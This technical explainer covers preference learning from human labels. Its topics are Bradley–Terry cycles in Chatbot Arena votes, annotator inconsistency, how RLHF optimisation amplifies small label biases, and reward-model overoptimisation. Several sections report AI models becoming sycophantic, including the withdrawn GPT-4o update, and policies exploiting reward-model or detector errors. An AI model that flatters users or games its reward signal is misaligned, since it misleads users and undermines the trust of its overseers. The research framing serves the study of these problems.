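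Direct evidence that a varies comes from a simpler task. Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who had to pick which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. Every participant was more accurate when the difference was larger, but the slope of the log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. For a difference of one step, one person would be right 61% of the time and another 94%. These slopes mix attention with eyesight and effort, and judging bars is very different from judging essays. Still, preference datasets pool people whose judgements probably differ in a similar way.

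### When every majority is right but the ranking is wrong

Uneven attention can mislead a Bradley–Terry fit even without defaults. In Xing's example, three answers have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and labellers see the difference between B and C much more clearly than anything about A. With one choice of numbers, the labels look like this:

| Comparison | True advantage | Attention | Log-odds | Labels for the better answer |
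|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

Most labellers choose the better answer in every comparison. But if all three pairs are equally common and C's score is fixed at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The reward model therefore ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, although 60% of labellers chose A. B's easy win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Unevenly distributed slips caused the same reversal in an earlier example, so a developer who sees the reversal can't tell whether labellers were careless or the differences were hard to notice.

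A learner that counted majorities instead of fitting scores would get this order right, but the labels alone couldn't confirm it. Suppose B were better than A by 1, with the same attention of 0.4 and a default of 0.8 in A's favour. The log-odds would again be 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the majority would wrongly prefer A.

Score gaps around a cycle of comparisons always add up to zero, but the log-odds in this example add up to 2.0 (0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A). Xing proves that scores can fit the labels exactly whenever the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero. A developer can therefore check whether labels contain a pattern that no scores could represent.

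### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied this check to public votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The data contained 57,477 votes comparing 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and then model pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

The cyclic share, the part of the squared log-odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2%. Random variation produces some cycles even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right, so Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and simulated votes from it 2,000 times. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The observed share has a p-value of 0.008.

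The result holds when the minimum is 50 or 200 votes per pair (p = 0.046 and 0.008), but it is weaker if each tie counts as half a win for both models (p = 0.06). The effect is also small. After a correction for sampling noise, using scores instead of the actual choice frequencies loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, compared with the one bit contained in the outcome of an evenly matched vote.

Xing doesn't claim that limited attention caused the cycles. The votes pool different prompts and different people, and pooling alone can create a cycle even if every voter notices everything. Suppose a third of prompts favour models X, Y and Z in that order, a third favour Y, Z, X, and a third favour Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two thirds of prompts. The platform also chose which models to pair, which could affect the result.

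A breakdown by subject doesn't show the cause either. The excess was largest for coding prompts, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against an expected 4.5% (p = 0.088), and smaller for creative writing. Xing considers this order consistent with the attention model because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematics showed no excess, although visitors would be expected to miss errors there too. The test gives fairly good evidence that one score per model can't fully describe these votes, but little evidence about why.

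### Bias and value are interchangeable

The cycle check can't detect a shared preference for longer answers, because a fixed bonus leaves the log-odds consistent. In the earlier egg-boiling example, answer A was worth 1.0 and the longer answer B only 0.6, but labellers judged B as if it were worth 1.2. Every choice probability would be the same if users really did benefit from the extra detail, so that B was truly worth 1.2 and labellers had no bias.

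In general, labellers with quality judgements q and a bonus b for some feature φ choose according to the sum q + bφ. For any number t, replace q by q + tφ and b by b − t. The new sum is

(q + tφ) + (b − t)φ = q + bφ,

so the labels have exactly the same distribution for every pair of answers. Setting t = b turns the whole bias into value. A value of t larger than b would mean that labellers actually undervalue length. This proves that labels alone can't separate a bias from a real preference, as long as both are possible.

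Because of this ambiguity, no method that uses only these labels can guarantee a loss below about 0.13. If length is a bias, writing B loses 0.4 compared with writing A. If length is a real benefit, writing A loses 0.2 compared with writing B. The safest mixture is to write B a third of the time, which loses about 0.13 in either case.

A learner that chose the simplest explanation of the labels would leave out the bias term and treat every fixed lean as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that choosing the simplest explanation fails much more generally. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. Only the actions are observable. Any reward fits any behaviour, because there is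 always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

Take a labeller who always clicks the longer answer. At least three explanations fit:

- The labeller likes long answers and chooses what they like.
- The labeller dislikes long answers and always chooses the opposite of what they like.
- The labeller has no preference and clicks the longer answer out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so an explanation in which the person wants the exact opposite is about as simple as the true one. Explanations like the three above are among the simplest, while a realistic account of human goals and biases is long. Part of this argument is only semi-formal, since program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann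 assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data.

To get further, the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake or a goal, which observation can't supply. People make these assumptions all the time, and often agree about when someone else is being irrational. A developer who uses informed second choices to identify bias also makes a normative assumption, usually a reasonable one, that a labeller who switches has corrected a mistake rather than given in to pressure.

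### Asking the same person twice, and allowing "no preference"

Anonymous labels show how often people choose one answer over another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study this choice distribution without assuming that Bradley–Terry holds. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask which kinds of disagreement could have produced the distribution. Changing how people give labels can separate some of the explanations for an even split.

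In their model, a person who compares A and B may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. If the form demands a choice, people with no preference toss a fair coin. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and let m be one person's average over many repeated judgements of the same pair. Three quantities then describe the population:

- The **average direction** μ is the average of m over people. A's share of the labels is (1 + μ)/2.
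- The **lasting disagreement** τ is the variance of m between people.
- The **no-preference share** α is how often people have no strict preference.

Anonymous labels identify μ and nothing else. Any α and τ from zero upwards fit the same labels, as long as

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70% of labels favour A, μ is 0.4 and α could be anything from 0 to 0.6. When α is 0.6, 40% of people prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 60% choose by coin toss, which adds 30 percentage points to each side. When α is 0, everyone has a firm preference, with 70% for A and 30% for B. A developer who sees only the labels can't tell whether 30% of users would be unhappy with A or none would.

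Asking the same people again identifies τ. For someone with average m, two answers match more often than they differ, by a margin of m². Averaged over people, this margin is μ² + τ. For two different people, the margin is only μ². Therefore

(how often two people disagree) − (how often one person disagrees with themselves) = τ/2.

Suppose labels split evenly, so two people disagree half the time. If each person also changes their answer half the time, τ is 0 and there are no lasting differences between people. If people never change their answer, τ is 1 and there are two fixed camps. If they change it 20% of the time, τ is 0.6, which would fit two equal camps whose members choose their camp's answer 89% of the time.

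Asking the same person twice doesn't identify α, because someone with no preference who tosses a coin each time can't be distinguished from someone who wavers between two real preferences. Letting people abstain identifies α but not τ. Doing both identifies all three quantities.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this on simulated labels from three kinds of population. The developer should average the labels in the first, personalise the policy in the second, and ask for more information in the third. A decision rule given only anonymous labels did little better than chance at choosing the right response, even with 512 labels per pair. With either repeats or abstentions alone, the rule still confused two of the three cases, and it reliably chose correctly in all three only when it had both. Because the team generated the data from its own model, the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't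 show that real labellers behave this way.

The number of labels needed depends on how detailed the answer must be. If 100 people each judge one pair twice, the standard error of τ is about 0.1 near an even split, which is small enough to distinguish two firm camps from none. Collecting this many labels for every pair in a large dataset would be very expensive. A developer could instead collect repeated judgments on a small random sample of pairs and estimate the average τ, though this wouldn't show which of the remaining pairs are contested.

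The method also relies on assumptions. If people repeat answers from memory, τ looks larger than it is. If people with no preference tend to pick the longer answer instead of choosing either with equal probability, the forced labels also give the wrong μ.

Even when the assumptions hold, the new data only partly separate the four explanations from the painkiller example:

| Why the labels split evenly | When the same person judges again | When people may abstain |
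|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | They often switch | Many abstain |
| One is better, but nobody notices | They often switch | Many abstain |
| Two groups want different things | They rarely switch | Few abstain |
| Labellers guess to finish quickly | They often switch | They may not bother |

Repeats make the two groups stand out, but neither change separates equal quality from a hidden mistake. Someone has to find the mistake to tell them apart. Saravanan and colleagues caution that lasting disagreement may come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values. A bias that everyone shares only moves μ. If all labellers reliably prefer the longer answer, they agree with each other, repeat their own choices, and never abstain.

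Rankings of three or more answers can also reveal different groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* proves that when there are many users with limited data from each, binary comparisons are not enough to identify users' differing preferences, but rankings of at least three answers are. Suppose half of users rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. Full rankings distinguish the two populations, because B is always in the middle in the first and only a third of the time in the second.

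### Do the responses reflect preferences at all?

Repeats can also test whether a labeller has a preference to measure. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer quite differently a few months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine people's labels. They divide responses into four types:

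- **Non-attitudes** come from people who have no preference but answer because the task requires it.
- **Constructed preferences** form on the spot and depend on which considerations happen to come to mind.
- **Measurement artefacts** come from misread questions or confusion about the task.
- **Genuine preferences** stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

They looked for these types in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated models' replies in conversation. In PluriHarms, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) created to study disagreement about harm, 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were.

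Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone rated the same reply by the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine but unsettled. These shares describe only people who had already been inconsistent, so they don't show how common each type is. The classification also relied on the researchers' view of whether anyone could care about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude.

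Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. But similar prompts can have different replies, which someone with stable preferences may well score differently. Of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts that the team examined more closely, only 65 also had identical replies.

PluriHarms tested whether wording changed the ratings. On three pairs of prompts that the team judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the equivalence of some pairs is debatable. One prompt asked about finding weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while its counterpart asked for detailed steps, so a careful person could rate them differently.

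### What the 18.6% measures

Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The details support a weaker conclusion than that noise could be deciding nearly one safety label in five.

Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small labelling teams by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether the harm rating was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150, which is probably where the published figure comes from. But a developer who filters out inconsistent raters would see only the 17 changes, and some of those could be chance, since two random panels of five will sometimes disagree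 on a close case.

The paper also says that filtering shifts average ratings by more than 13 points, but the 13.2 points are the difference between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves moves the overall average by half that difference, about 6.6 points.

A more basic problem is that PluriHarms may count careful rating as inconsistency. It contains no exact repeats, so it measures how much each person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 80 therefore counts as more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for pupils' personal details, although the second person may have paid more attention to each prompt.

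The filter could remove real minority views along with the noise. Inconsistency correlated strongly with lower harm ratings (r = −0.65), so the filter mostly removes permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as evidence that unstable judgements push safety labels in a permissive direction. But people with stable views could produce the same correlation if they consider most borderline prompts harmless and only the worst ones dangerous.

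The original PluriHarms study gives some support to the second reading. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Models adapted to individual raters also predicted ratings better than models that treated everyone alike, which wouldn't happen if the differences were pure guesswork, though part of that gain could come from learning who tends to use high or low numbers.

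To find out whether the filter removed real opinions or noise, researchers could have the excluded raters judge the same prompts again a few weeks later. Similar ratings would mean it removed real opinions, and very different ratings would mean it removed noise. Checking the excluded raters' demographics wouldn't settle the question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that traits such as age, education and politics hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filtered group could have a normal demographic mix and still lack most of its permissive members.

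None of these results transfers directly to pairwise labels, because people can use a rating scale inconsistently and still rank replies in the same order. Someone who rates two replies 87 and 70 one week and 54 and 40 the next has lowered both ratings by about 30 points but would choose the same reply both times. But a change of two points can reverse a choice between close replies. Consistency tests also don't detect lasting differences in how labellers interpret a word such as "helpful".

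### Splitting the variation between items and people

With enough overlapping judgements, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation in labels comes from the item, the annotator and everything else. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* does this for 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they judged whether their own and each other's labels and reasons made sense, without knowing who had written them.

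The analysis first treats the consensus label as the truth and counts every departure from it as an error. It then treats each annotator's own view as the truth and counts an error only when someone later rejects their own label. From the variances it reports, one can work out how much of the variation assigned to items, annotators and labelling rounds belongs to each:

| What counts as an error | Items | Annotators | Rounds |
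|---|---|---|---|
| Departing from the consensus | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Later rejecting one's own label | almost 0% | almost 100% | not estimated |

Both rows cover the same annotators and sentences, but changing the definition of an error shifts the apparent source of errors from difficult sentences to unreliable people. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high for ambiguous sentences, though the measure of ambiguity came partly from the annotators' own disagreement. Yet two months later, annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on those sentences, apparently because each had a reading that still made sense to them.

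In the model of who accepted whose labels, judges accounted for 49% of the estimated variation, items for 40%, and particular pairings of labeller and judge for 10%. Some annotators were stricter than others, and some pairs consistently understood each other better. The paper concludes that individual interpretation describes this task better than a single truth does, but warns that two people may agree because they share a shortcut, such as judging sentences by their word overlap. The study also had only four annotators, which is very few for estimating how much people in general differ.

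Ordinary preference data would support much weaker conclusions than the full design because, if each person judges a pair only once, the unexplained variation mixes momentary slips with that person's lasting opinion about that pair. Only repeated judgments by the same person can separate the two. Even the full design can't detect an error that everyone shares. If all four annotators misread a sentence in the same way and kept to that reading two months later, both versions of the analysis would record no error.

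## How optimisation enlarges small label errors

Training a policy on learned scores can turn a small bias in the labels into a large bias in the policy's outputs. The KL penalty λ largely determines how large that bias becomes, and we can calculate the effect exactly for an idealised policy.

### From a 55% lean to 88% flattery

As before, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

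where π₀ is the starting policy. Let π* be the policy from the earlier formula, with probabilities π₀ · exp(r/λ) / Z. Solving that formula for r and substituting the result turns the objective into

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, so training multiplies every answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ).

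Suppose judges choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time, which is a log-odds gap of log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. If the starting policy produces both equally often, training with λ = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.20/0.1) ≈ 7.4. The trained policy produces the flattering answer 7.4/8.4 ≈ 88% of the time.

| KL penalty λ | Factor on the odds of flattery | Share of flattering answers |
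|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

The policy reproduces the judges' split at λ = 1 and exaggerates it at smaller values. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

The factor of 7.4 applies whether or not the answers are equally good. With λ = 0.1 and a plain answer that is better by 0.3, the policy flatters 5% of the time if the labels are unbiased and 27% if they are biased. If the plain answer is better by 1.39, flattery stays below 0.001% with either set of labels. The result also depends on how often the policy flatters before training. A policy that starts at 2% ends at 13%, and one that never flatters can't learn to do so in this model.

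Developers can also use a reward model without further training by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. This method uses only the order of the scores. If half the answers are flattering and they differ in no other way, any bonus for flattery, however small, makes best-of-4 return a flattering answer unless all four samples are plain, which is 94% of the time.

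### Which features grow

The same formula tells us what happens to any feature g of the answers, such as their length. Its average under the trained policy is E₀[g · exp(r/λ)] / E₀[exp(r/λ)], where E₀ is an average over the starting policy. Differentiating with respect to 1/λ gives

rate of change of E[g] = E[gr] − E[g] · E[r] = Cov(g, r),

with the averages on the right taken over the current policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this and use it to predict when training makes a model more agreeable.

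For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in average score between answers with and without it, where p is the current share of answers that have it. In the flattery example, the share first rises by 0.25 × 0.20 = 5 percentage points per unit of 1/λ, but by only 2 points per unit once it has reached 88%. A feature can also spread when judges don't care about it. If friendly answers contain more emojis and judges reward friendliness, training will increase the number of emojis.

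We can also let g be the true quality of the answer. Training then improves quality as long as quality and score have a positive covariance under the current policy, and after that it makes quality worse. Take the earlier egg-boiling example, where A is worth 1.0 and the longer B is worth 0.6 but scores 1.2. Add an answer C that gives no cooking time and is worth 0, and start with all three equally common:

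| KL penalty λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 39% | 47% | 14% | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 37% | 60% | 3% | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 88% | almost 0% | 0.65 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

Quality rises at first because the scores correctly rank C last. Once C has nearly disappeared, further optimisation mainly replaces A with B. The reward model in this example fits the labels perfectly, so more labels wouldn't change any of these numbers.

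The effects of gentle training also may not predict those of stronger training. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of change. Suppose every correction of a user's mistake scores 1, while 95% of agreeable answers score 0 and the other 5% score 2. Corrections score higher on average, and gentle training (λ = 1) lowers the share of agreeable answers from 50% to 33%. Stronger training (λ = 0.1) instead raises it to 99.9%.

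### What optimisation does to independent noise

Random label errors have no common direction. Suppose judges favour neither a flattering answer nor a plain one, and a developer collects 100 labels per prompt. The estimated gap then has a standard error of about 2/√100 = 0.20, as large as the bias above. At λ = 0.1, the policy might flatter 88% of the time on one prompt and 12% on the next, but its average over many prompts stays near 50%. With 10,000 labels per prompt, the standard error falls to 0.02, and the policy typically flatters between 45% and 55% of the time on each prompt. If judges truly preferred the flattering answer 55% of the time, the policy would still flatter 88% of the time with that many labels.

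Noise does have a cost when the policy picks from many answers, because the answers with the highest scores tend to be those whose quality the reward model overestimates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for a score that is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected true gain is then the apparent gain multiplied by

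Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better on average. True quality still rises with the score, so this kind of noise makes optimisation less effective but doesn't make the result worse than the starting point.

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward model, in an experiment that later work still builds on. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons and also served as the target. The team trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a policy against them. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the learned score kept rising.

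With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and k₁ and k₂ for fitted constants, the gold score followed

d(k₁ − k₂d) for best-of-n, and d(k₁ − k₂ log d) for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the peak is at d = k₁/(2k₂). Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. They think the gold score falls after the peak mainly because optimisation pushes the policy towards text unlike the training comparisons. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of the training answers but stops being true at extreme lengths.

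DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the target.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels contained no mistakes and the labeller was the target, so the whole fall came from the difference between the learned and gold models. Better data and bigger models can reduce that difference, so the fall is not an error floor in the sense used here. In the egg-boiling example, by contrast, quality falls although the reward model has learned the labels exactly. A developer who sees a policy get worse during training could have either problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people intend and that their experiment leaves this out.

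### Does preference training make models more sycophantic?

Shapira and colleagues applied the covariance rule to prompts in which a user states a false belief. If Bradley–Terry holds, the average score gap between agreeable answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that the agreeable answer wins. This average can be negative even when the agreeable answer is favoured in most pairs. For example, if an agreeable answer wins 55% of the time against each of nine corrections and 5% of the time against a tenth, the average gap is −0.11, and gentle training would reduce agreement with the false belief.

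To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the team had a model write 64 agreeable answers and 64 corrections for each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeable answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n made the answers more sycophantic as n grew, while on the others it made them less sycophantic. Part of this result follows from the method, since choosing the highest-scoring answer must favour whichever group tends to score higher. But the team had measured the difference in average scores on a different model's answers, so the test still shows that the difference carries over between models.

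Most prompts therefore pushed towards correction, and the total effect depends on the mix of prompts. Sycophancy rose in the one pair of models that Shapira and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning. The experiment also started from finished reward models, so it can't separate bias in the labels from faulty generalisation.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main cause. They tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. The scores below are percentages, from the end of instruction tuning to the end of preference training:

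| Sycophantic behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Affirms the user in personal matters | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four cases, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

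Percentage points understate changes near the top of the scale, though. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% roughly doubles the odds of agreement, a larger effect than any fall in the table. The models are also small, and frontier models wrote a sizeable part of the instruction-tuning data. Those frontier models had gone through preference training, so the open models may have picked up their bias indirectly, which Yang, Zehr and colleagues say their method can't rule out.

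In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models defer to a claim in the prompt even before any post-training, but that giving up a stated answer after "Are you sure?" is rare in most base models and common after instruction tuning. Preference training then made models less likely to give up their answers in Tülu 3 and more likely to in OLMo 2.

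The covariance rule would lead us to expect these mixed results, because a reward can favour agreement in one training recipe and correction in another. The results are evidence against the claim that preference training always makes models more sycophantic, but not against the mechanism.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows the mechanism at work over time, with AI judges instead of people. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasised it and another with a judge that favoured its opposite. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two grew steadily:

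| Training steps | Average difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

After 1,000 steps, the difference was positive for all 20 values. It was still modest, and the team had chosen the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, some differences were positive and others were negative.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

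The best-known public case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Its more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that the GPT‑4o update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

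For example, suppose the main reward scores a plain answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If λ = 0.1 and the starting policy gives each answer equally often, the trained policy gives the flattering answer 5% of the time when only the main reward counts, 20% when user ratings get a fifth of the weight, and 73% when they get half.

But user ratings were only one of several changes in the update, which also altered how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that in combination they may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The case is good evidence that user feedback can help push a deployed model towards flattery, but neither post reports a test in which OpenAI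 removed one change at a time, so we don't know how much the ratings contributed. Thumbs ratings also differ from pairwise labels, since a user judges a single answer and can choose not to rate it.

OpenAI's pre-launch review missed the problem partly because its measurements had the same weakness as the training signal. Small trials with real users, which relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because the user signals were positive.

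### How far to optimise with a given number of labels

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The learner has M comparisons and a KL budget K. However it uses them, its average gain over the starting policy is at most

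s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines a limit from the KL budget with a limit from the data. A standard inequality limits the gain under the KL budget to at most K/t + ts²/2 for every positive t, and choosing t = √(2K)/s makes this s√(2K). This is about what a learner would gain by picking the best of e^K random answers. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The learner has no information about the others, so on average it can't do better than the best of those 2pM.

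Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when both budgets are large. It picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair. The same form holds when labels follow Bradley–Terry instead of always favouring the better answer, although noisier labels can shrink the guaranteed gain and make the pattern appear later.

Returns from additional comparisons diminish very quickly. If p is 1%, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the upper limit on the gain from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations. The practical rule is to set K close to log(pM), because a smaller K leaves some of the data unused and a larger K risks over-optimisation. Since p is an idealised quantity that developers can't easily measure, the rule is more useful for adjusting K than for choosing its first value. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding log 10 ≈ 2.3 to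 K, which for best-of-n means sampling ten times as many answers.

For the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, different growth curves fitted the peak gain as follows:

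| Gain grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M for this model, but the difference was statistically significant for the larger models with noiseless labels. With Bradley–Terry noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, R² was between 0.95 and 0.96, and log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model.

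These experiments test how the gain grows with data more than they test the rule for K. For each M, the team chose the number of samples that gave the highest gold reward, which a developer can't observe.

They also don't test human bias, because the 70-billion-parameter model was both the labeller and the target. If people who share a bias had supplied the labels, the formula would describe the gain in what those people reward. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and flattery adds 0.20 to the score but is otherwise unrelated to it. With p = 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the rule gives K ≈ 8. For normally distributed scores, this corresponds to λ = 1/√(2K) = 0.25, and a policy that initially flatters half the time will end up flattering 69% of the time. With ten times as many labels, the rule raises K to 10.3, and flattery rises slightly, to 71%.

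### Changing the optimiser instead of the labels

Stopping early, or using a larger KL penalty, limits every kind of over-optimisation without requiring the developer to know what is wrong. In the egg-boiling example, the best stopping point is near λ = 0.4, where average quality is 0.73. But the policy still writes the worse answer B more often than A. It also misses most of the improvement that correct scores would allow, since always writing A would give 1.0. Even at the same λ, unbiased labels would give 0.84. Finding the stopping point also requires some measurement of true quality, because the learned score keeps rising past it.

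A KL penalty doesn't specifically target flattery. A policy that flatters half the time can move to flattering every time with a KL divergence of only log 2 ≈ 0.69, out of a budget of 8. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

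If the developer knows which feature judges overvalue, training can subtract a penalty for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops agreement with false claims from rising above its starting level:

penalty = λ · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative,

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/λ) over the starting policy's agreeable and correcting answers. In the flattery example, m₁/m₀ is 7.4, so the penalty is 0.1 × log 7.4 = 0.20. It cancels the bonus exactly, and the policy flatters half the time, as it did before training. Among all policies that meet the limit, this one stays closest to the ordinary RLHF policy.

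The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a model that was already sycophantic after instruction tuning, like those that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested, would stay that way. The correction also needs a detector that identifies when the model agrees with a user's false claim, because penalising all agreement would train the model to contradict users who are right.

Optimisation then exploits the detector's errors. If the detector misses a fifth of flattering answers, those answers keep their bonus of 0.20 while the rest lose it. At λ = 0.1, the policy still flatters about 70% of the time, mostly in ways the detector misses. At λ = 0.05, it flatters 92% of the time. Shapira and colleagues likewise warn that training against a detector may exploit its errors, and they haven't tested their correction in full training.

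*IR³* (2026) proposes a version in which the developer sets a hard limit on the exploited feature. The penalty rises automatically while the policy is above the limit and relaxes once it is below. Nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance, but someone still has to identify the feature and decide how much of it is acceptable. Correcting one known feature may also leave other problems in place. In the DPO experiments from 2024, a penalty on length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

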